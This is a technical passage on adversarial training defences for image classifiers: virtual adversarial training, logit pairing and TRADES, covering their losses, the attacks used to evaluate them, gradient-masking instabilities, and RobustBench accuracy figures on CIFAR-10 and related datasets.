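| Euclidean attack, used in training | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| L∞ attack at 8/255 | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| Colour attack | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| Spatial attack | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| Worst of the four attacks on each image | 1.24% | 31.27% |

Accuracy on the attack used in training barely changed, consistent with the small and uneven gains in the earlier tests. The gains on the other attacks were much larger, but some of those attacks were tested less thoroughly. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the Euclidean and L∞ tests but only 20 optimisation steps for the colour and spatial attacks. Tests with short gradient attacks have repeatedly overstated the robustness of models trained with logit penalties, so the 5.6-point gain on the L∞ attack is more trustworthy than the 46-point gain on the spatial one.

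The gain also depends on the weight λ. In a separate comparison with λ = 0.5, accuracy under the spatial attack rose only from 0.79% to 17.44%. For networks trained against L∞ attacks, the same weight raised accuracy under the spatial attack from 6.34% to 19.50% and accuracy under the L∞ attack by half a percentage point, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.53% to 83.18%.

Replacing the adversarial copy with a randomly perturbed one raised accuracy under the spatial attack further, to 42.25%, but reduced accuracy under the L∞ attack, which was used in training, from 50.98% to 40.59%. Pairing with adversarial copies had not reduced robustness to the L∞ attack.

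The penalty also helped when the defender later updated the model. After fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone, a network without the penalty lost 24 points of accuracy against the original Euclidean attack, while one trained and fine-tuned with it lost fewer than 8. The Euclidean figures come from AutoAttack, so this result doesn't depend on the short spatial attack. Initial training took about 17 hours to reach the best checkpoint with the penalty, compared with about 9 hours without it.

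## Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training looks for the small perturbation that changes a model's prediction most, and penalises that change, measured by a KL divergence. This requires no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) proposed the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to lower test error when labels are scarce, not to defend against attacks. When other researchers tested it as a defence, it gave some robustness, but less than methods that search longer for the perturbation or that also predict labels for the unlabelled images.

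### The model's own prediction as the label

Adversarial training looks for the perturbation that makes the correct label least likely. An unlabelled image has no known correct label, so Miyato and colleagues use the model's current prediction as a "virtual" one. Let p(x) be the vector of class probabilities that the model gives image x. The change caused by a perturbation r, and the worst perturbation within a Euclidean budget ε, are

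$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big), \qquad r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D(r)$$

The local distributional smoothness of the model at x is −D(r_vadv). It is zero if no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, and negative otherwise. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus α times the average of D(r_vadv) over all images, labelled or not. In the experiments, α = 1 worked well enough that only ε was tuned.

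Each update treats the clean prediction p(x) as fixed and moves only the perturbed prediction. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) tested letting both predictions move on unlabelled images, without giving those images guessed labels. The network learned to assign every class the same probability, which made the penalty tiny but left test accuracy close to chance.

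### Finding the perturbation

The obvious way to find r_vadv is to follow the gradient of D from the clean image, as FGSM does with the cross-entropy. But D is zero at r = 0 and can never be negative, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first useful information is in the second-order term:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The perturbation of length ε that maximises this expression points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the maximum is ½ε²λ₁.

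For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing its eigenvectors directly would take far too long. Miyato and colleagues instead use power iteration, which starts with a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats if necessary. Each multiplication scales d's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 1 and d starts with equal components along both eigenvectors, the ratio between them is 10 to 1 after one iteration and 100 to 1 after two.

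They never need to compute H itself. Because the gradient of D is zero at the clean image, its value a tiny distance ξ away gives the product directly:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

They set ξ to 10⁻⁶. Each iteration needs one backward pass through the network, and an update with one iteration needs three in total, compared with eleven for adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

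One iteration was enough in practice. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), the test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The form of H helps to explain this. If J is the matrix of the logits' gradients with respect to the input, then

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

With K classes, this matrix has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so for CIFAR-10 at most nine of the 3,072 are non-zero. With two classes there is only one, and a single iteration finds its eigenvector exactly. Miyato and colleagues caution that the largest eigenvalues may be closer together on other data, in which case one iteration may be too few.

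A multi-step attack such as PGD could still find a more damaging perturbation. The power iterations all measure gradients within 10⁻⁶ of the clean image, so extra iterations only improve the estimate of H at that point. PGD moves away from the image and recomputes the gradient at each new point, which matters when the model's gradient changes within the perturbation budget.

The eigenvector also has no preferred sign, because r and −r give the same value of rᵀHr. The random starting vector determines which one the method uses. In a two-class problem, one lowers the score of the predicted class and the other raises it, so about half of the perturbations are ones an attacker would never choose, because they make the model more confident in its existing answer.

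### Lower test error with few labels

Smoothing predictions around unlabelled images can reduce test error because it pushes the decision boundary away from them. If the images form clusters, the boundary tends to fall in the gaps between them, and a few labels can then determine the class of a whole cluster. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane.

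They also compared the method with a version that skips power iteration and penalises the change under a random perturbation:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Test error, random perturbation | Test error, virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 (all) | 6.30% | 5.81% |

A network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels with neither penalty had an error of 6.67%. For small perturbations, the random version penalises the average eigenvalue of H instead of the largest. If only one of 3,072 eigenvalues is non-zero, the average is 3,072 times smaller than the largest, so random noise barely tests the model's most sensitive direction.

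The budgets that gave the lowest test error were larger than those used in security research. The researchers described the CIFAR-10 images perturbed at the best ε as "on the verge of total corruption". On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they also tried adding a term that rewards confident predictions. With 4,000 labels and a larger network, this term cut the CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 13.15%.

### KL divergence and squared logits

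Kannan and colleagues tried virtual adversarial training on MNIST while developing adversarial logit pairing. It improved on their adversarial training baseline, but logit pairing did better at several settings of the penalty weight and other parameters, and when they reversed the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. They suggested that this could be because the gradient of the KL divergence can saturate, becoming too small to have much effect, or because the KL divergence does not change when every logit of an image shifts by the same amount.

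In a two-class example of saturation, one logit is z and the other is fixed at 0, so the model gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The table compares the two penalties when a perturbation changes z. The last column gives the size of the KL gradient with respect to the perturbed logit, which equals the difference between the first class's probabilities before and after the perturbation.

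| z, clean | z, perturbed | Squared difference | KL divergence | KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −10 | 400 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The first two perturbations move the logit equally far, so the squared penalty is 4 for both. But the second changes the predicted class, and its KL penalty is about 2,300 times larger. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly ½p(1 − p)(Δz)², where p is the probability of the first class on the clean input. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model is confident. Miyato and colleagues derived the same factor for logistic regression.

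Kannan and colleagues are right that the gradient can saturate, but it does so where both predictions confidently agree. In the third row, where the perturbation has completely reversed a confident prediction, the gradient is close to its maximum. The KL penalty therefore concentrates on perturbations that change the answer, which seems sensible for a defence. The risk is that training depends more on how well the search finds such perturbations. If a weak search lowers a logit only from 10 to 8, the gradient of the KL penalty is almost zero, even if a stronger attack could lower the logit to −1. A squared penalty would still push the two logits together.

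The two penalties also respond differently to the scale of the logits. When a logit changes from 2 to 1, the KL divergence is 0.067 and the squared difference is 1. If both values are multiplied by five, the KL divergence falls to 0.006 and the squared difference rises to 25. A network can therefore reduce its KL penalty by becoming more confident, as long as the training perturbations do not change its predicted class. Very large logits can also make adversarial examples hard for gradient attacks to find, so a low KL penalty found by a weak search is poor evidence of robustness.

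The other suggested reason, that KL divergence is unaffected by a shift shared by all logits, has no direct bearing on robustness, because such a shift does not change the predictions. Adding 3 to both logits of the perturbed copy increases the squared penalty by 18 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Kannan and colleagues suggest only that penalising the shift may affect how training proceeds.

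Their MNIST result is weak evidence for either explanation. They gave no figures for virtual adversarial training. If they used the same test as for their published results, its accuracy fell within the 3-point gap between adversarial training and logit pairing. When Mosbach and colleagues used stronger attacks, that gap was small enough to be chance. The methods also generate training perturbations differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. TRADES, which also uses a KL penalty, with a multi-step search, did better than logit pairing under AutoAttack, so the KL divergence itself is unlikely to be a serious handicap.

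### Tests against multi-step attacks

In their one robustness test, Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without virtual adversarial training, made virtual adversarial examples on each, and classified all of them with both networks. The network trained with the method made far fewer mistakes on images that people could still recognise. But the attack used the same kind of search that the network had trained against, so, as with FGSM training, the result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

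Uesato and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They trained networks on 4,000 labelled and up to 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, or 1,000 labelled and up to 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. Because they were testing L∞ attacks, they replaced the power iteration with a single full-size FGSM step, then compared this version with one that used the same KL loss but ten PGD steps. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN. The second and third rows are calculated from the differences they reported.

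| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| KL penalty, one-step search | about 39% | about 81% |
| KL penalty, ten-step search | about 45% | about 83% |
| Ten-step search, KL penalty and guessed labels | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All images with their true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Virtual adversarial training raised accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. Searching for the perturbation over several steps instead of one added another 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. The extra steps probably helped less on SVHN because the perturbation budget was about a third as large, and a single step is a better approximation over a short distance. The single-step and multi-step versions used the same KL loss, so the loss cannot explain the difference between them.

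The number of steps may not explain all of it, however. In the ten-step version, Uesato and colleagues took the model's predicted class as the label and searched for a perturbation that would change the prediction, because this worked better than searching for the largest KL divergence. Maximising the KL divergence can make the model more confident in its prediction instead of changing it. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.99 gives a KL divergence of 0.78, while lowering it to 0.4, which changes the prediction, gives only 0.18. If a random starting point happens to make the model more confident, following the gradient of the KL divergence will increase its confidence further.

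The choice of norm is harder to assess, because this comparison used L∞ perturbations throughout. Power iteration works only for a Euclidean budget, and the budgets in the original experiments were not meant to cover L∞ attacks. The best ε for fully labelled MNIST was 2.0, whereas changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, the standard L∞ budget for MNIST, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4 (assuming pixel values from 0 to 1). An attacker can therefore go far outside the region that the original method smooths. A larger Euclidean budget could in principle cover these attacks, so the size of the budget may matter more than the norm.

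These accuracies are also only upper bounds, because Uesato and colleagues did not use the stronger attacks from their later experiments in this comparison. Their strongest attack, MultiTargeted, aims at each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. It reduced the accuracy of their best model from 63.65% under the 20-step attack to 56.30%. A network trained with a one-step search could easily lose more accuracy than their best model did.

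Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) also adapted virtual adversarial training to robust classification in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They found it improved only slightly on robust training with labelled images alone. Their own method, which assigns a guessed label to each unlabelled image, was 3 to 6 points more accurate.

### Robust training with unlabelled data

Unlabelled images can help with robustness because only part of a model's error under attack depends on labels. The error rate under attack is at most the clean error rate plus the share of images on which some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, and that share does not depend on labels. In the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained, accuracy fell from 87% on clean images to 46% under attack, so changed predictions accounted for 41 of the 54 points of error.

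Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. both train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to guess labels for the rest, and then train a robust network on all the images. A KL penalty only discourages the network from changing its current prediction when an image is perturbed, and that prediction may be poor early in training. A guessed label also gives the network a target.

Both groups analyse why wrong guesses do limited damage, using a simple two-class model in which each input is Gaussian noise in d dimensions added to either μ or −μ. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown that one labelled example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy in this model, while robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d. Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d are enough for a robust error of at most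 1%. Their method guesses the sign of each unlabelled input, flips those it guesses to be negative, and averages them all, which removes most of the noise. Wrong guesses shrink the average's component along μ but do not reverse it as long as more than half of the guesses are right.

Training on real images was similarly tolerant of wrong labels. When Uesato and colleagues used a first classifier that mislabelled 48% of the CIFAR-10 images, the final network was still 6.3 points more accurate under attack than networks trained on labelled images alone.

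Both groups then kept all the CIFAR-10 labels and added new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches. The table shows Uesato and colleagues' results at 8/255, with a TRADES network trained only on CIFAR-10 for comparison.

| Added images | Layers | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
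| 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

In a 34-layer network, 200,000 extra images appeared to add 5 points under the 20-step attack but added only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. Most of the improvement under MultiTargeted came after the researchers also tripled the network's depth. Adding 500,000 images made the results worse, which they attribute to the larger number of images that did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

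Carmon and colleagues selected their 500,000 images with a classifier trained to recognise pictures outside the ten classes. Their network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and had 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.9%. They did not use the MultiTargeted attack, which might remove some of this 7-point gain in accuracy under attack. Self-training on the same images without a robust loss reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra images gave no protection by themselves.

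They also obtained a result that does not depend on the choice of attack. They replaced the search for the worst perturbation with random Gaussian noise, much like the random version that Miyato and colleagues had found less effective at lowering test error. At test time, their classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Randomised smoothing can then certify, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length changes that answer. The extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

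## TRADES, a KL penalty computed with a multi-step attack

Like virtual adversarial training, TRADES penalises the KL divergence between a model's predictions on an image and on a perturbed copy, but it finds the copy with a multi-step attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) designed it as a defence from the start, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy in its main CIFAR-10 result by only a few points, so it has held up better than the other pairing penalties. But with other settings, the same loss can produce networks whose accuracy under PGD greatly overstates their robustness.

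### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues start from a way of counting errors. A classifier fails on an input under attack for one of two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the clean input, or it classifies the clean input correctly but the decision boundary passes within the perturbation budget. No input falls into both groups, so the shares add up exactly:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

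The natural error R_nat is the error rate on clean inputs, and the boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs in the second group.

Lowering the natural error can raise the robust error. For example, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between consecutive strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

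The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in this example because every input lies within the perturbation radius of inputs from the other class. Photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than 8/255 in many pixels, so the example doesn't show that CIFAR-10 classifiers must give up clean accuracy to become robust.

### From error counts to a loss

Gradient descent can't minimise an error count directly, so the next step is a differentiable upper bound. For two classes, let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the sign of a score f(x) decide the class. A perturbed input x′ gets a different prediction from x when f(x)f(x′) is negative. Let φ be a surrogate loss such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)), which is at least 1 whenever its argument a is zero or negative. Then

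$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(\beta f(x)f(x')\big)$$

R_φ is the average of φ(f(x)y) on clean inputs, and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier could reach. The function ψ depends on the choice of φ and converts excess loss into excess errors. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, can be any positive number because multiplying by it does not change the sign of f(x)f(x′). The last term does not use the label, so it counts every changed prediction, even when the original prediction was wrong.

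Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved in general, since the two sides are almost equal for some distributions and classifiers, though not necessarily for all. On a classifier that separates the MNIST digits 1 and 3, they measured a difference of 0.006 to 0.007 between the two sides, which they call very small. But the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded. They estimated the maximum with 20-step PGD, and a stronger search could only have widened the gap.

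For more than two classes, the method replaces φ with losses on probability vectors. In the KL form that most later work uses, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The original formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions instead of the KL divergence. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which doesn't depend on x′, so the search for x′ is the same in both forms. But the link to the bound is weaker in the KL form. With two classes, the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, whenever the perturbation changes the predicted class. The KL divergence can be close to zero. For example, if the probability of the first class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction changes and the divergence is 0.0008. A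 low KL penalty therefore implies few changed predictions only if the cross-entropy loss on clean examples has also moved the predictions well away from 50%.

The order of the two predictions also varies. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first.

### One training step

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, each batch had 128 images and the budget was 0.031, slightly under 8/255. One update works as follows:

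1. The network computes its class probabilities p(x) for each clean image.
2. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, to get a starting point x′.
3. It takes ten steps of size 0.007 in the direction of the sign of the KL gradient, and clips every pixel to the budget after each step.
4. It computes the cross-entropy on the clean images and the KL penalty on the resulting pairs, then updates the parameters.

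The attack adds noise to its starting point because the KL gradient is zero at the clean image, as in virtual adversarial training, so a search that began there would never move.

A tiny amount of noise is enough because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a very small gradient produces a full-size step. The first step resembles one round of power iteration, and the other nine continue the search further from the image. Ten steps of 0.007 can move a pixel across its whole allowed range.

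TRADES takes about as much computation as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues say such training is more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### How the loss differs from its relatives

| | Virtual adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a label loss | Clean | Clean and perturbed | Clean |
| Penalty on the pair | KL divergence | Squared distance between logits | KL divergence |
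| What the search maximises | Second-order estimate of the KL divergence | Loss on the label, or progress towards a target class | KL divergence |
| Usual search | One power iteration | Multi-step PGD | Ten-step PGD from slight noise |
| Clean prediction in the penalty | Fixed during the update | Free to move | Free to move |

Uesato and colleagues found that, without labels, a network can learn to give every class the same probability if the penalty is also allowed to change its prediction on the clean image. In TRADES, the cross-entropy loss on each image's label prevents this.

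Zhang and colleagues stress two differences from adversarial logit pairing: their search maximises the same quantity that training then minimises, and their penalty has a theoretical justification. In logit pairing, an attack on the label may miss the perturbations that change the logits most. Matching the search to the penalty avoids this problem but later turned out to cause others.

One of their baselines shows how much the attack contributes to robustness. It used a similar pairing penalty but made the second copy with random Gaussian noise instead. The network had 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.15% under 20-step PGD.

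### The claimed result and what survived

The main network was a WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, trained at β = 6. Its accuracy was 84.92% on clean inputs, 56.61% under 20-step PGD and 56.43% under 1,000-step PGD. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% accuracy under the 20-step attack.

Other attacks in the same evaluation were much less informative. The Carlini–Wagner attack, as configured there, left 81.24% accuracy, nearly 25 points more than PGD did. Transferred attacks also lowered accuracy less than white-box ones, as expected when gradients are usable. Examples built on the Mądry-style network left TRADES with 70.14% accuracy.

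An entry based on TRADES also came first among about 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The defences, built for Tiny ImageNet, returned only a predicted label, so attackers could not use gradients. Each defence was tested against the five best attacks from a parallel track. The average Euclidean perturbation needed to fool the TRADES entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

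RobustBench lists the TRADES CIFAR-10 network at 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.5 points below the 20-step PGD figure. Uesato and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 52.58% with their MultiTargeted attack. RobustBench lists the Mądry-style network at 44.04%, so standard adversarial training had a similar drop of about three points.

Losses of this size are ordinary for a sound defence that was first evaluated with a single attack. A defence that depends on masked gradients loses far more. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10. k-Winners-Take-All, which replaces the usual activation function with a discontinuous one, is a similar case on RobustBench. AutoAttack left it at 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD reduced that to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different network of the same type left 0.16%. Four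 other published defences on RobustBench have between 0% and 1.35%.

### What the penalty weight buys

Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, at ten values of β, and the table shows some of them. The CIFAR-10 attack is 20-step PGD at the usual budget of 0.031, and the MNIST attack is 40-step PGD at 0.1, a third of the standard MNIST budget.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD |
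|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As β grows, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5, with the final step from 4 to 5 adding only 0.4 points and lowering clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, the whole range of β changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

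The wide network shows the same pattern. At β = 1, it had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Zhang and colleagues found that values of β between 1 and 10 worked well, but they judged this by PGD, which is least reliable for TRADES at the low end of that range.

### When TRADES masks gradients

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks repeatedly with identical settings and different random seeds. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, with β = 3, batches of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Some runs behaved normally and others did not, as these two show:

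| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is more accurate than the regular one on clean images and under PGD, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. A random search without gradients lowers accuracy by over 16 points more than PGD does, a clear sign of gradient masking. Researchers commonly use short PGD runs to choose which checkpoint to keep and which settings to publish, which here would lead them to select the weaker network.

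Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. Out of ten CIFAR-100 runs for each setting, these were unstable:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. The number of classes seems to matter too. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two runs in three were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3, and none at β = 6.

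Reducing the learning rate during training, as most researchers do, removed the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. At β = 1, three CIFAR-100 networks averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

These counts cast doubt on comparisons that use TRADES with a low β on datasets with many classes and report only PGD. They don't undermine the published CIFAR-10 network, which used β = 6 and lost only 3.5 points to AutoAttack. They also make the trade-off harder to measure, because lowering β to recover clean accuracy moves towards the settings where PGD overstates the remaining robustness.

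To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues tracked how far PGD was from finishing its search. For a perturbed image x^k and a loss gradient g at that point, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x,\; g\rangle$$

FOSC is zero when every pixel has moved as far as the budget allows in the gradient's direction, and large when the attack has stalled elsewhere. In one unstable run, FOSC jumped at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The KL penalty's gradient spiked in the same batches, but the cross-entropy gradient stayed steady.

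At about the same time, the network's training accuracy on perturbed images briefly rose above its accuracy on clean ones. The perturbations were helping the network classify the images, which sometimes happens when an attack searches for the largest KL divergence. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to these perturbations and settles in a state where gradient attacks work poorly.

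They tested the explanation by changing only the search, using ordinary PGD on the label to produce the perturbed copies and keeping the same KL penalty. These runs showed almost no masking. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.98%, about the same as for regular TRADES runs, but clean accuracy fell from 53.42% to 50.26%. This suggests that the fault lies in combining the KL penalty with a search that maximises the same KL divergence, although Li and colleagues treat the instability as a reason to distrust logit pairing in general.

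### Repairing an unstable run

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. Their clean training accuracy dropped slightly as FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difficult batch that forced a large parameter update. As a remedy, they check FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, imitate such a batch by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also do not save checkpoints whose FOSC is too high.

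| CIFAR-100 runs | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds as unstable, with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The repaired runs match the regular ones, and the check adds little computation because validation already runs the attack. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so the check would not detect the masking that very large logits produce. A comparison with Square Attack would detect both kinds of masking.

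Adversarial weight perturbation, another apparent remedy, made instability more common. It also perturbs the network's parameters during training, to flatten the loss. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with it, compared with seven without it. For most purposes, the simplest precautions are a β of about 6, a reasonably large batch and a test with a gradient-free attack.

### Changing the KL term

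Because the clean prediction is free to move, the penalty pulls on both members of each pair, and not equally. Let p be the clean probabilities, from logits z, and q the perturbed ones, from logits z′. The gradients of the divergence are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_i} = q_i - p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

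Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one to 0.4. If the clean probability was 0.99, the penalty's gradient has size 0.59 for the perturbed logit and only 0.05 for the clean logit, so training mostly corrects the perturbed prediction. If the clean probability was 0.7, the gradients are 0.30 for the perturbed logit and 0.26 for the clean one, so the penalty lowers the network's confidence on the clean image almost as strongly as it raises it on the perturbed one. This is one way a larger β can reduce clean accuracy.

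A loss that decouples the two effects can weight them separately. Cui and colleagues proposed such a loss in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), and RobustBench lists two of their CIFAR-10 networks. The one trained without added images is a WRN-34-10 with 85.31% clean accuracy and 57.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter 4 points above the original TRADES network. Other methods gain at least as much. Three networks of the same size, also trained without added images, reach 57.30%, 57.81% and 58.04% under AutoAttack, and come from papers on filtering the training data, augmenting it and training with larger perturbations.

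The other network, a WRN-28-10, used 20 million generated images. Compared with a network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang and colleagues (2023), that has the same architecture and used the same number of generated images, its robust accuracy is higher (67.73% against 67.31%) and its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower. The difference in robust accuracy is 42 test images in 10,000, which is too small to credit to the loss without repeated training runs.

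*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* changes the penalty's target on unlabelled images. It compares the robust network's perturbed prediction with the prediction of a separate, ordinarily trained network. This target stays fixed, so the robust network cannot lower the penalty by making its own clean predictions less certain.

### Where robust accuracy stands

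The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It is a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who added 300 million generated images to training, about 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in July 2026, all from 2018 to 2024, so the record has stood for two years. Progress may have slowed, or it may only be that fewer researchers now submit models.

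RobustBench doesn't record which loss each network used, but groups of entries with the same architecture give a rough idea of what data contributes. These are all WRN-70-16 networks:

| Added images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated (Wang and colleagues) | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

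The use of generated images coincides with a gain of 13.5 points at a fixed network size. Their quality appears to matter as much as their number, since the 2023 network used half as many as its predecessor and did better.

Large networks seem to need extra data before their capacity helps much. Without added images, going from a WRN-34-20 to a WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for a WRN-28-10 and 66.10% for a WRN-70-16.

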